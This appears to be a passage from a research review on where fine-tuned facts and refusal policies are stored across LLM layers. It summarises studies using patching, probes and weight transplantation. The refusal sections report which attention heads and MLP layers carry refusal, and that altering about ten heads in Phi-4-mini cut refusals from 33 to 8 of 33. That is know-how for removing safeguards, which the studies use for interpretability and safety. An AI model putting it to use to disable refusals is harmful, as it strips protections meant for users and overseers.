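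A second experiment avoids most of these problems. Zhang, Xie and Zhang trained a LoRA adapter on mathematics in one layer of Llama2-7B at a time. Adapters in higher layers improved mathematics more and did less harm to general question answering, while those in the lowest layers brought little gain and larger losses. The differences were only about one or two percentage points. They support training the upper layers to add a skill while preserving old knowledge, but they don't show that the old knowledge moved.

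The adaptation method based on this finding penalises changes to the lower layers most heavily. Before commonsense training, Llama-7B scored 29.8% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge. After training, it scored 28.3% with this method and 23.1% with ordinary LoRA. Guessing among four options would give 25%, so the original model had little measurable knowledge to preserve on this test.

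### Learning to recite a fact without learning to use it

A film headline tests only whether the model can complete a familiar kind of sentence, which it could do just by learning that two names tend to occur together. Zhang, Li and Wu argue in *Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models* that fine-tuning on plain statements mostly teaches such co-occurrences, and that these are stored in different layers from associations the model can reason with.

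They invented 20 pairs of linked facts, for example that the capital of Andoria is Copperton and that Copperton is famous for its lion. One set of training texts, called Narrative, stated each fact directly in ten wordings. Another set, called Referencing, only implied the facts. In our own example, a Referencing passage would state that Merin is coloured red and Lumo green, then that the capital of Norvessa is coloured green. Each passage mentions several cities, so the right one does not stand out by appearing most often with the country.

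The researchers tested what the models had learned with two log probability ratios. The first compares the right city with a wrong one after "The capital city of Andoria is". The second compares the right city's probability after "is" with its probability after "is not". For LLaMA 3 8B trained on Narrative, the first ratio was 13.6 and the second only 0.003. The model gave Copperton, the right city, a much higher probability than a wrong city, but it gave Copperton almost the same probability after "is not" as after "is". In the terms used earlier, Narrative training produced acquisition with poor boundedness. After training on Referencing, both ratios were clearly above zero.

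The two versions of the 8-billion-parameter model also differed in what they could do with the facts:

| Test | Accuracy after Narrative | Accuracy after Referencing |
|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 100% | 100% |
| Multiple choice | 58.2% | 98.8% |
| Reversed question (which city is famous for its lion?) | 52.5% | 97.5% |
| Indirect reasoning (which city's animal runs faster?) | 65.0% | 84.0% |
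| Two facts combined | 38.8% | 92.5% |

The gap remained with a larger model. LLaMA 3 70B, trained with LoRA adapters, combined two facts correctly 35.0% of the time after Narrative training and 91.2% of the time after Referencing training.

Zhang, Li and Wu located what each model had learned by applying weight transplantation to the whole text. They reset the weights to their pretrained values one layer after another, once from the bottom up and once from the top down. After Narrative training, accuracy on direct questions depended mainly on changes in the middle layers. Those changes had no effect on the reasoning tests. Multiple-choice accuracy depended on the lowest third of the layers whichever texts the model was trained on, and after Referencing training, accuracy on direct questions did too.

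Training only the lowest third of the layers did not produce a usable fact. With Narrative texts, the 8-billion-parameter model scored 51.2% on multiple choice after this training, compared with 58.2% when every layer was trained. The researchers think the model can learn co-occurrence in any layers that training can change, and that once it predicts the text perfectly, almost nothing is left to drive further learning. They got better results by training every layer, resetting the upper two-thirds, and training again on the same texts. Multiple-choice accuracy rose to 71.3%, and accuracy on two combined facts rose from 38.8% to 51.2%. The layer map therefore describes training in which the whole model could change, and it does not carry over to training restricted to one band of layers.

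### Moving a fact within the model

Dai, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize*, study the same failure and call it the Knowing–Using Gap. They fine-tuned six Qwen and LLaMA models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, on facts from a biomedical and an academic database. Before training, the models correctly answered at most about 6% of questions about these facts, and afterwards they answered nearly all of them. But on biomedical questions that chained two of the facts, accuracy was between 8% and 18%. Chaining facts was hard even when each fact had its own training run.

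Their test, self-patching, starts with a question the model answers incorrectly and locates the tokens that name the entity in the question. It copies the residual stream at those tokens from one layer to the same tokens in another layer of the same model. Repeating this for every pair of layers gives a grid. On the diagonal, the two layers are the same, so the patch changes nothing. If a patch anywhere else produces the correct answer, that means the model already had a usable representation of the fact, but at the wrong depth.

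The best moves raised accuracy on chained biomedical questions considerably. For the Qwen models, the researchers also tried a prompt that asks for step-by-step reasoning, and a patch taken from an unrelated fact:

| Model | Unaided | Step-by-step prompt | Patch from an unrelated fact | Self-patching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 7.8% | 13.2% | 15.0% | 44.0% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 11.4% | 28.8% | 18.4% | 54.2% |
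| Qwen2.5 7B | 12.4% | 39.0% | 19.4% | 50.4% |

The self-patching figures are upper bounds, because Dai and colleagues used the most effective layers, and identifying those requires knowing the answers. Even an unrelated patch helped a little, so disturbing the computation accounts for part of the gain, but clearly not most of it. Asking for the steps helped more in the larger Qwen models. In the largest, it produced about 70% of the gain from patching, leaving accuracy 11 points lower than with patching. This fits the idea that the model has both facts but has trouble combining them in a single pass.

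The moves that worked best took the entity's representation from an early or late layer and put it in a middle one. Dai and colleagues infer that fine-tuning stores a fact in early and late layers, where the middle layers that do the reasoning can't access it. This is puzzling for the early layers, because whatever they write to the residual stream should still be there in the middle layers unless something deletes it. Inserting an early representation also removes everything the layers in between have added, so in those cases the fact might already reach the middle layers, but those additions interfere with its use.

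Zhang, Li and Wu find that the middle layers contain co-occurrence statistics that are useless for reasoning. This does not necessarily contradict the other study, because the two methods measure different things. Resetting weights shows which of fine-tuning's changes a behaviour depends on. Self-patching shows at what depth the rest of the network can use a representation, and the weights that use it may date from pretraining. A fact could therefore depend on new weights in the lowest third of the layers and still have its effect through old weights in the middle.

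The recall route that Nief and colleagues found might also help explain the gap. To say which animal the capital of Andoria is famous for, a model must first recall Copperton and then the lion. If it retrieves Copperton only in the last quarter of its layers, few layers remain for the second step. A fact added to the model's representation of "Andoria" in the early layers would be available in time. This is a conjecture, because the grafting experiments did not include questions that combine two facts, and the studies of reasoning did not graft weights by token position.

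Dai and colleagues turned their diagnosis into a training method. While the model learns the single facts, an extra term pulls the entity's representation in a middle layer towards its own later representation:

loss = ordinary loss + λ × mean of ‖h_mid − h_late‖² / ‖h_late‖²

Here h_mid is the residual stream halfway up the model, h_late is the stream three-quarters of the way up, and the mean is over the entity's tokens. Training treats h_late as fixed in this term, so the term updates only the layers up to the middle one. With λ = 1, accuracy on chained questions nearly doubled in the two Qwen models tested and rose by about 20% in two LLaMA models, with no loss in recall of the single facts. This accuracy kept rising after the model had memorised the facts, when ordinary fine-tuning had stopped improving it. In one of the Qwen models, applying the term to the tokens before the entity,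 or between two late layers, gave little or no improvement.

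## Where is a refusal decided?

Chat models usually learn a policy of refusing harmful requests, and researchers have studied this policy more closely than any other. Like the rule about missing email recipients, it needs a gate, but models often over-refuse, or turn down harmless requests. The question "How do I kill the lights in my room?" should get an ordinary answer despite the word "kill".

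Most of the evidence suggests that a model first detects that a request is harmful and then acts on that, rather than going straight from the request's wording to a refusal. The evidence also suggests that attention heads account for much of the model's ability to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, while most of the weights that safety training has to change are in the MLPs. But none of the studies has traced the whole decision to one layer or component.

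### Recognising harm and refusing

A chat model receives each request inside a template, a fixed set of tokens that mark where the user's text begins and ends. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) compared the residual stream at the last token of the user's request with the residual stream at the last token of the template, after which the model starts its reply. They studied Llama 2 Chat 7B, Llama 3 Instruct 8B and Qwen2 Instruct 7B.

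When a model behaves well, it refuses the harmful requests and answers the harmless ones, so one can't tell whether a vector encodes harmfulness or refusal. Zhao and colleagues therefore looked at the model's mistakes. They first averaged the vectors of harmful requests that the model refused, and separately those of harmless requests that it answered. They then scored the vector h of any other request at the same layer and position:

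s = cos(h, average refused harmful request) − cos(h, average answered harmless request)

Here cos is cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. A positive score means the request looks more like a harmful one that was refused.

At the last token of the request, harmful requests that the model went on to answer were grouped mainly with other harmful requests, and harmless requests that it went on to refuse were grouped mainly with other harmless ones. At the end of the template, both kinds were instead grouped by whether the model answered or refused. This second grouping appeared in early layers in Llama 3 and Qwen2, but only in later layers in Llama 2. This suggests that when a model refuses a harmless request, it has often already represented the request as harmless, and the error comes afterwards.

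The separation is less clean for individual requests than for averages. Zhao and colleagues also averaged the score at the first position over all layers and used it as a detector, with zero as the dividing line. Among harmless requests that the model had refused, the detector correctly classified 100% in Llama 2, 78.5% in Llama 3 and 91.6% in Qwen2. Among harmful requests that the model had answered, the figures were 93.9%, 59.3% and 54.6%. In Llama 3 and Qwen2, the detector therefore classified more than 40% of these harmful requests as harmless, even though it used the position that is supposed to encode harm. Some failures to refuse could be failures to recognise harm, although Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that zero may not be the best dividing line.

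To test whether the model uses this information, the researchers computed two directions. The harmfulness direction is the harmful average minus the harmless average at the first position, and the refusal direction is the refused average minus the accepted average at the second. Adding either one to the vectors of a harmless request can make the model refuse it, so refusals alone don't distinguish the two. The researchers therefore followed each harmless request with a question that told the model to reply "Certainly" if the request could cause harm and "No" otherwise. Adding the harmfulness direction moved the reply from "No" towards "Certainly", as if the request had become harmful, while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No". The two directions also have a cosine similarity of only about 0.1 in Llama 2.

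After Zhao and colleagues trained the models to comply with harmful requests, the harmfulness scores of such requests hardly changed. The researchers report a similar result for the refusal representation. The training may therefore have changed how later computation uses both representations, rather than removing the refusal and leaving the recognition of harm intact.

*Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) examined a multilingual mixture-of-experts model, in which a router selects among several alternative MLPs for each token. Harmful and harmless requests were furthest apart around layer 9, although the separation was weak. The change in the residual stream that accompanied refusal grew from a length of 2.2 at layer 4 to 81.7 at layer 18, and it was nearly perpendicular to the harmfulness direction at every layer. The difference in direction is better evidence than the growth in length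 that recognizing harm and refusing are separate processes, because the whole stream tends to grow as layers add to it.

*Tracing the Dynamics of Refusal* (2026) applied causal tracing to 40 pairs of harmful and harmless prompts. The effect was strongest in intermediate layers at the tokens immediately after the harmful word, and weaker at the end of the prompt. Many studies of refusal examine only the last token, so they would miss this peak.

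### The same recognition with different policies

If recognising a kind of request is separate from responding to it, two models should be able to recognise the same kind of request and respond differently. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (Frank, 2026) looked for such cases using questions about subjects that are politically sensitive in China, such as Tiananmen Square and Xinjiang.

In all nine models tested, a linear probe could perfectly separate 24 sensitive questions from 24 matched controls. But in Qwen3-8B, one of the nine, probes did equally well at separating questions about food from questions about technology, and even at separating questions with randomly shuffled labels. With only 48 examples and thousands of dimensions, almost any division is possible. Frank therefore trained each probe on five sensitive topics and tested it on a sixth. Shuffled labels gave about 50%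 when the probe had to classify questions it had not been trained on, while the true labels gave much more:

| Model | Probe accuracy on a new topic | Accurate answers | Propaganda | Evasion | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 99.0% | 3% | 94% | 12% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 93.8% | 0% | 78% | 41% | 0% |
| GLM-4-9B | 94.8% | 88% | 0% | 3% | 12% |
| Phi-4-mini | 99.0% | 34% | 9% | 59% | 0% |

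The last four columns come from human ratings of 32 Chinese-language answers per model, and one answer could fall into more than one category. Political sensitivity was almost equally easy to detect in four of the models, but their policies for handling it were entirely different. Another model, GLM-Z1, answered all 32 sensitive questions in English but refused about a fifth of them in Chinese, so a single model's policy can depend on language as well as subject.

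The probe figures somewhat overstate accuracy because Frank reports the layer that scored best on the test itself. Accuracy averaged over a band of middle layers chosen in advance was 78.8% in GLM-4 and 83.3% in Phi-4-mini. The probes were also trained on different questions from those used to produce the answers in the table. Even so, it is hard to see how differences in detection could explain such large differences in behaviour. Something between detection and behaviour must explain them, and Frank calls it routing.

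### Searching for the gate

In *How Alignment Routes*, Frank (2026) then tried to find the components responsible for routing. The main analysis uses 120 pairs of prompts for each of three models, Qwen3-8B, Phi-4-mini and Gemma-2-2B. In one pair, one prompt asks what happened at Tiananmen Square in 1989 and the other asks what happened at the Berlin Wall that year. The search combines several tests, three of which matter most here.

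Output attribution measures how much a component directly pushes the model towards a refusal. The last matrix in a model associates a vector u with every token in the vocabulary. Leaving out a rescaling step, the attribution of a component that adds x to the residual stream at the last position is

attribution = x · (average u of refusal tokens − u of the first token of the control answer)

Frank subtracts each component's attribution on the control prompt from its attribution on the sensitive prompt. A component with a large positive difference writes more strongly towards refusal when the prompt is sensitive. The difference leaves out indirect effects, so a head that affects refusal only through other heads can score close to zero even if refusal depends on it.

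Activation interchange, a form of activation patching, is meant to find such heads. The model first writes a short answer to the control prompt. Let L(p) be the average negative log-probability of each token of that answer when the prompt is p, so that a higher L means a less likely answer. L is normally higher after the sensitive prompt, and the difference is the gap:

gap = L(sensitive) − L(control)

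necessity = [L(sensitive) − L(sensitive, with the head's control activation)] / gap

sufficiency = [L(control, with the head's sensitive activation) − L(control)] / gap

Suppose L is 3.0 after the question about Tiananmen Square and 1.0 after the one about the Berlin Wall, a gap of 2.0. If replacing one head's activation in the Tiananmen run with its activation from the Berlin Wall run lowers L from 3.0 to 2.9, the head's necessity is 0.1/2.0, or 5%. If the opposite replacement in the Berlin Wall run raises L from 1.0 to 1.02, its sufficiency is 0.02/2.0, or 1%. Each reported figure is the average effect divided by the average gap over all pairs.

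Knockout tests whether later heads depend on the candidate. Frank silenced the candidate and remeasured the output attribution of selected later heads. If they now push less towards refusal, they were using something the candidate provided.

In Qwen3-8B, the head that Frank identifies as the gate is in layer 17, about halfway up the model. Output attribution would never have found it, since it ranked 292nd of 1,152 heads. Interchange gave it a necessity of 1.13% and a sufficiency of 0.34%, the strongest combination among the ten heads tested. Knocking it out reduced the attribution of five of six later heads. Frank calls these later heads amplifiers, because they seem to strengthen a signal that the gate starts. The other two models had a similar arrangement:

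| Model | Layer of the candidate gate | Necessity | Sufficiency | Later heads suppressed by knockout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 17 | 1.13% | 0.34% | 5 of 6 |
| Phi-4-mini | 13 | 3.37% | 3.31% | 3 of 5 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 13 | 8.45% | 1.34% | 2 of 3 |

The Qwen heads' attention patterns fit these roles. The gate attends to the sensitive word in sensitive prompts and to punctuation in matched controls. The amplifiers mostly attend to formatting tokens, which contain little information about the subject unless an earlier head has moved it there.

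### How much the small effects show

The Qwen effects are small but unlikely to be due to chance in the choice of prompts. When Frank randomly reversed the signs of the measurements 10,000 times, no reversal produced as strong a combination of necessity and sufficiency, even counting only the best of the ten heads each time. In a smaller check on 20 pairs, knocking out the gate suppressed later heads by an average of 10.5%, compared with 3.9% for ten randomly chosen heads at similar depths. One of the random heads reached 7.7%, so the gate's effect is unusually large but not far outside the range of other heads.

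Even so, replacing the gate's activation with its control activation leaves nearly 99% of the gap in Qwen3-8B. Other components must carry the same information or act independently of this head. Frank therefore calls the gate a trigger within a distributed process and does not claim that it contains the policy. The search also does not show that the gate is the only trigger, because it tested interchange on only ten heads, all of which had done well in an earlier screen.

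The gap may also reflect differences in subject between the paired prompts. In the example above, the control answer is about the Berlin Wall, so even an uncensored model would be unlikely to give it in reply to a question about Tiananmen Square. A head that only carried information about which event the question concerned could therefore appear both necessary and sufficient. Frank matched the pairs for structure and seriousness, but this cannot remove a difference that comes from the subject. The concern is greatest for Qwen3-8B, which refused only 9 of the 120 sensitive prompts, eight of them about Tiananmen Square. Most of the evidence for its refusal gate therefore comes from prompts that it did not refuse.

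This objection applies less to the knockout results, since they measure a push towards refusal tokens, but those results are mixed. In each of the three models, silencing the gate made one of the tested later heads push more strongly towards refusal. In Phi-4-mini, this was the head that Frank identifies as the top amplifier. A simple chain in which the gate switches on the amplifiers would not produce this result, but parallel routes that partly compensate for each other might.

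MLPs also contribute, supplying about 23% of the direct attribution in Qwen3-8B on varied prompts and about 61% when all the prompts concerned a single topic. On a related internal measure, interchange in the most important MLP layers had an effect of 5.2 to 8.7, compared with about 2 for the gate. Some difference is expected because an MLP is half of a layer, while the gate is a single attention head. The search concentrated on attention, so its results don't show that the rest of the model matters less.

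Frank also screened nine more models, of up to 72 billion parameters, but did not run the knockout test on them. Each had a candidate head, with a necessity between 1.0% and 4.7%, but its location was not always stable. In Llama-3.2-3B, the candidate moved from layer 13 to layer 27 when the number of prompt pairs rose from 16 to 120. In Llama-3.3-70B, two selection methods gave different heads, in layers 77 and 26. In all four comparisons between a smaller and a larger model from the same family, the candidate was proportionally deeper in the larger one. The gate therefore can't be assumed to sit halfway through a model's layers.

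### From internal effects to actual refusals

None of these measures shows that the model would have refused less often without the gate. Frank tested this in Phi-4-mini by intervening on different groups of heads while the model responded to harmful requests. Human raters who did not know which heads had been altered judged 33 responses for each condition.

| Heads altered in Phi-4-mini | Responses that were refusals |
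|---|---|
| None | 33 of 33 |
| The gate alone | 32 of 33 |
| Five heads in layer 13 | 30 of 33 |
| Seven heads in layer 16 | 30 of 33 |
| Ten heads across several layers | 8 of 33 |
| A mixed group of 26 heads | 14 of 33 |

The result for the gate alone is inconclusive. The 95% interval for the change in refusal runs from a fall of 15 percentage points to a rise of 8, so a modest effect is possible, but the gate alone clearly does not turn refusal on and off. The results for changes within a single layer are also inconclusive. The only large effects came from groups spread over several layers, and the group of ten reduced refusal by 76 points.

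This is good evidence that the control of refusal is distributed in Phi-4-mini. It is weaker evidence on whether those ten heads are special, because no condition altered ten randomly chosen heads across the same layers. The larger group also had a smaller effect than the group of ten, so one can't estimate a group's importance from its size. In Gemma-2-2B, intervening on all the selected bands of heads reduced refusals only from 30 to 29 out of 30, despite the clear internal effects.

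In *On the Role of Attention Heads in Large Language Model Safety*, Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2024) found a single head in Llama 2 Chat that influenced refusal far more than Frank's gate does in Phi-4-mini. Such heads affected refusal mainly through which parts of the prompt they drew on. Models fine-tuned from the same base model also had overlapping safety heads, which suggests that some of these heads acquire their role, or at least a tendency towards it, before safety training.

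### Transplanting safety training

Interchange and knockout test a finished model, so they don't show which weights safety training had to change. Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026) addressed this in *Localizing Safety Alignment* with weight transplantation. They copied some of the weights from a safety-trained model into a less restrictive model with the same architecture, then counted how many harmful requests the hybrid refused.

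Their main pair was RealSafe-R1-7B, which had received safety training on about 15,000 examples, and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which had not. Both have 28 layers. The largest test used 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests:

| Weights taken from the safety-trained model | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Attention, all layers | 8 | 2 |
| MLPs, all layers | 61 | 33 |
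| First five layers | 8 | 0 |
| Middle five layers | 8 | 0 |
| Last five layers | 8 | 0 |
| First half of the layers | 24 | 4 |
| Second half of the layers | 44 | 7 |

Zong and colleagues kept only harmful requests that the safety-trained model refused and the other model answered, so the two original models score 100 and 0 by construction, apart from random variation in their answers. The 61 is the share of this difference that transferred with the MLP weights, not the rate at which the hybrid would refuse harmful requests in general. For the other 39 requests, the new MLPs were not enough when the rest of the model kept its old weights.

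The researchers filtered the harmless requests in the same way, keeping those that the safety-trained model wrongly refused and the other model answered. The 33 therefore means that a third of the safety-trained model's mistakes in this sample transferred with its MLPs, along with 61% of its correct refusals. Like the 61, it is not an ordinary refusal rate. Zong and colleagues conclude that correct refusal and over-refusal are not cleanly separable at the level of MLPs and attention. The figures support this, since the component that carried the most correct refusals also carried the most mistakes.

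The filter also limits what this test can show about gating, because it excludes harmless requests that the safety-trained model answered correctly. A hybrid that had learned to refuse without acquiring the whole gate would probably refuse some of those requests, and this test would not detect that. A separate test used 30 harmless prompts from OR-Bench, a benchmark designed to provoke over-refusal. Hybrids with all the new MLPs refused between 3 and 6 of them, so any damage to the gate did not have a dramatic effect on those prompts.

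### Which layers carry the transplant?

Zong and colleagues next divided the MLPs into seven blocks of four layers, counting from layer 0, and transplanted one block at a time. Layers 8 to 11 restored the most refusals, 13 of the 100, and only one over-refusal. Layers 20 to 23 restored 11 refusals, layers 4 to 7 restored 8, and the remaining blocks restored between 4 and 7 each. The difference between 13 and 11 is too small to rank those two blocks with confidence, and no block came close to the 61 restored by the full set.

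Smaller tests, using 30 prompts from each of three benchmarks, also point to layers 8 to 11. The researchers added a second pair of models for these tests, Llama-3.1-8B and a safety-trained relative, saferlhf_ultra_sft, both with 32 layers. For each combination of pair and benchmark, they ran a search that built a hybrid by repeatedly adding the block that increased refusals most. All six searches added layers 8 to 11 first.

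That record is less impressive than it sounds. In the second pair, layers 8 to 11 alone restored two refusals on one benchmark, one on another and none on the third, where no other block restored any either. On that third benchmark in the first pair, layers 8 to 11 tied with four other blocks at three refusals each. The researchers broke ties by counting answers that were safe but not refusals, so that count decided the first choice in two of the six searches.

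The second pair supports the result about MLPs. Transplanting all of them restored 21, 4 and 17 of 30 refusals on the three benchmarks, while transplanting attention restored 5, 0 and 0. But the pairs differ on depth. In the first pair, the second half of the layers did at least as well as the first half on every benchmark. In the second pair, the first half restored 18, 2 and 10 refusals, and the second half restored 0, 2 and 0. Layers 8 to 11 are also at slightly different relative depths in models of 28 and 32 layers.

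Refusal seems to depend heavily on particular layers in some models. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) found that the existing refusal behaviour in three models depends on a few consecutive layers. Copying only those layers into another model would not necessarily make it refuse, and the results of Zong and colleagues suggest that it often would not.

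### Blocks that do not add up

If each block made an independent contribution, one could add their separate effects to predict the effect of several together. The searches by Zong and colleagues show that this fails. On the 100 harmful requests, refusals changed as follows:

| Number of MLP blocks transplanted | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused | 13 | 29 | 42 | 52 | 54 | 64 | 61 |

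The second block added was layers 16 to 19. Alone, these layers restored at most 7 refusals, but adding them to layers 8 to 11 produced 16 more. A plausible explanation is that the later MLPs learned to respond to something the earlier MLPs write to the residual stream, which is largely missing when the earlier MLPs keep their old weights.

Zong and colleagues put more emphasis on the end of the table, where six blocks produced 64 refusals and all seven produced only 61. A difference of three is not convincing by itself, because the models choose their words partly at random. In the OR-Bench test, the researchers added blocks for the first pair in three different orders. All three orders had produced the same hybrid by the seventh block, yet the recorded numbers of over-refusals were 3, 3 and 6 out of 30. The search also chose each block by its score on the same prompts that appear in the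 results, which tends to exaggerate a peak.

The smaller tests had larger drops. On one benchmark, the first pair went from 24 refusals with six blocks to 19 with seven, while over-refusals rose from 9 to 11. On another, the second pair fell from 8 refusals to 4 when the seventh of its eight blocks was added. Five of the six searches had a drop, but the block responsible varied, so no particular block is always harmful. Some of the drops may be noise, and repeated runs would be needed to tell which are real.

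Over-refusal on the 100 harmless requests rose from 1 with one block to 23 with six and 33 with seven. The 64 correct refusals and the 23 mistakes come from separate searches with different orders, so together they don't show that leaving out one block gives the best hybrid. The hybrid with 64 correct refusals lacks layers 0 to 3, while the one with 23 mistakes lacks layers 16 to 19. Only the last column describes the same hybrid in both tests.

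Layers within the best block also interact. Layer 8 alone restored 3, 5 and 6 refusals on the three small benchmarks, and adding layer 9 reduced these to 2, 3 and 2. The counts are very small, but they fell on all three benchmarks.

### How a gate in attention and a transfer through MLPs could both be real

Frank finds the trigger for refusal in an attention head, and Zong and colleagues find that attention weights transfer almost no refusal. These findings are compatible because the two methods test different things. Interchange identifies which differences in activations between a sensitive and a harmless prompt affect a finished model's output. Transplantation identifies which weight changes are enough to produce refusal when everything else stays as it was before safety training. Likewise, in the six-layer model with the email rule, patching found both the old head and the new MLP, whereas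 grafting found only the MLP.

The transplant supports part of this explanation. The hybrid refused 61 requests even though all its attention weights came from the model without the safety training, so the old heads could already move whatever information between tokens those refusals required. The old heads may include a gate like Frank's, and safety training may have mostly taught the MLPs to turn the gate's signal into a refusal, but this is an interpretation, not an established result.

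Two findings fit this interpretation. Zhou and colleagues found that safety heads overlap between models with a common base, as would be expected if the heads existed before the policy, although similar fine-tuning could also have changed the same heads in each model. *From Detection to Refusal* (2026) identifies separate roles for heads that detect harm, heads that contribute to the refusal, and MLP units that also affect safety.

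Siu, Grant-Richards and colleagues (2026) provide the closest support in *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms*. They looked for the components that together write the refusal direction into the residual stream. In four models, between 28% and 48% of the components below a chosen layer accounted for most or all of the effect. Attention supplied most of the difference between harmful and harmless requests. The MLPs' contributions were more spread out, and some pushed against refusal. In Phi-4-mini, the selected group included only two attention components, one of them in layer 13, the layer of Frank's candidate gate. The selected MLPs were in layer 4 and layers 6 to 13. Having few attention components and many MLPs would make it hard to transfer refusal through attention weights alone.

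The results could also be reconciled if the new MLPs act before the gate as well as after it. In Qwen3-8B, the signal that a prompt is sensitive forms in layers 15 and 16, just below the gate. If safety training changed the MLPs that help form such a signal, the different input could make an old head trigger refusals even though its own weights had not changed. The gate would then appear in attention when one looks at activations, although the change that made it work was in the MLPs below.

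Testing these accounts would require using both methods on the same pair of models. One could look for the gate in RealSafe-R1-7B, check whether the same head already responds to harmful words in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, and then check the hybrid with only the MLPs replaced. The first account is more likely if the head responds the same way in all three models, and the second is more likely if it responds only after the new MLPs are in place. Even a head that already responds in the DeepSeek model may not have formed during pretraining, because that model had been fine-tuned before this safety training.

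## What is learned when only early, middle or late layers are trained?

Grafting and transplantation test which changes mattered after training that could alter every layer. One can also restrict training to certain layers and see what the model fails to learn. Ramnauth and Scassellati did this by putting LoRA adapters in one band of layers at a time. They report that the model learned new facts best when the adapters were in late layers. For policies, they report that late layers were better for learning the action and middle layers were better for learning when to withhold it.

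The result for facts is well supported within these experiments, though other studies that trained only some layers found nearly the opposite. The split within policies is less certain. Models with late adapters do apply policies where they should not, but the published error rates imply that middle adapters teach the action just as well.

### The design of the experiment

Ramnauth and Scassellati compared five kinds of lesson. Besides facts and behavioural policies, the models learned new words, causal rules and procedures. For each kind, the researchers wrote 25 specifications, such as Norvessa's capital or the rule about missing recipients. Each specification had up to 12 training examples and 22 test prompts: 5 direct, 5 paraphrased, 6 for transfer and 6 negative controls, which fall outside the lesson, like the request for an email to Maya. The scores are

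acquisition = ½ × (accuracy on direct prompts + accuracy on paraphrases)

transfer = accuracy on transfer prompts

boundedness = accuracy on negative controls

In the policy lessons, the model answers with a label instead of acting, so the task is closer to classifying requests than to handling them. The correct label for "Draft a thank-you email" means "ask for the recipient", and the correct label for the request for an email to Maya means "no policy applies". Ramnauth and Scassellati acknowledge that their benchmark is synthetic and that lessons overlap more in practice.

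Some kinds of lesson take more examples to learn than others, so the researchers first chose how many training examples per specification to use for each kind. They trained full-stack adapters on different numbers of examples and chose the smallest number that brought both acquisition and transfer to at least 95% of the best results. This was 8 for facts and procedures and 10 for words, policies and causal rules.

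The main model was Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers. Each localised adapter covered eight neighbouring layers in the early, middle or late part of the model. The three windows add up to 24 layers, so the other eight were trained only in the full-stack condition. Ramnauth and Scassellati define the windows by relative depth, without layer numbers, and call them a coarse view. All adapters had rank 8 in every layer they covered, and each result is an average over three random seeds.

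### New words, causal rules and procedures

The three other kinds of lesson show that no single depth is best for everything. Each cell below gives acquisition, transfer and boundedness, in per cent:

| Lesson | Full stack | Early | Middle | Late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New word ("daxel" means bird) | 99.7 / 84.9 / 39.7 | 97.2 / 40.6 / 68.0 | 86.4 / 50.7 / 44.2 | 76.3 / 55.0 / 33.7 |
| Causal rule (opening Valve A lowers the temperature) | 100.0 / 80.2 / 50.0 | 93.5 / 55.1 / 28.4 | 98.5 / 68.0 / 50.0 | 96.3 / 58.7 / 44.7 |
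| Procedure (a device is ready only after three steps) | 82.7 / 68.7 / 75.1 | 74.9 / 33.8 / 44.0 | 75.6 / 62.4 / 76.4 | 60.0 / 58.7 / 82.0 |

The model learned new words almost as well with early adapters as with adapters in every layer. Middle adapters gave the best transfer of the three windows for causal rules and procedures. Late adapters had the highest boundedness for procedures, but partly because they made the model call 8.3% of complete procedures incomplete.

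To test whether the lessons have different profiles, the researchers subtracted the full-stack scores from the localised ones and measured how far apart the resulting profiles were. They then shuffled the lesson labels 10,000 times. Fewer than one shuffle in a thousand produced differences as large, so the profiles do differ. But the lessons also differ in their prompts, budgets and rules for scoring negative controls, so the test can't show that the kind of knowledge causes the difference.

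Some individual scores also changed considerably when the researchers later retrained the same localised adapters for a control described below. For new words, transfer with early adapters rose from 40.6% to 64.2%, making the early window the best of the three. For procedures, boundedness with early adapters fell from 44.0% to 11.1%. A difference of 10 or 20 points in this study is therefore informative mainly if it recurs.

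### Facts: late is the best of three poor choices

| Adapter | Acquisition | Transfer | Boundedness |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0% | 15.3% | 99.3% |
| Full stack | 89.6% | 82.0% | 33.3% |
| Early | 32.4% | 20.4% | 37.6% |
| Middle | 38.0% | 35.3% | 46.9% |
| Late | 52.1% | 63.1% | 57.1% |

Late adapters outscored early ones by 19.7 points on acquisition and 42.7 on transfer, and the transfer advantage was at least 35 points in every run. (Ramnauth and Scassellati report 95% bootstrap intervals, but with three runs such an interval is just the range from the smallest difference to the largest. They ask readers to treat their p-values as descriptive for the same reason.) Late adapters scored higher on transfer than on acquisition, although transfer is supposed to be harder. Part of the reason may be that some transfer prompts are easy to guess, since the untrained model got 15.3% of them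 right (first row) without having seen any of these invented facts.

"Late is best" applies only to the comparison between windows. The full stack taught the model far more, and this is not because it had four times as many trainable parameters. The researchers matched the number of parameters in two ways, using rank times the number of layers as the measure of capacity. In one control, they raised the rank of the localised adapters from 8 to 32, so that

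32 × 8 layers = 8 × 32 layers = 256

Acquisition with late adapters stayed at about 50%. The other control cut the full-stack adapter to rank 2 across 32 layers, which matches the size of a rank-8 adapter in eight layers (2 × 32 = 8 × 8 = 64). It still reached 87.2% acquisition, while the late adapter reached 50.9%. At equal size, the model learned far more with an adapter spread across all layers than with one confined to any of the three windows.

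The late adapters may just learn more slowly, though. Full-stack acquisition rose from 51.7% with six examples per fact to 89.6% with eight, and the late adapters with eight examples did about as well as the full stack had with six. The researchers chose the budget using full-stack adapters only, so a few more examples might have closed much of the gap, and might also have changed the order of the three windows.

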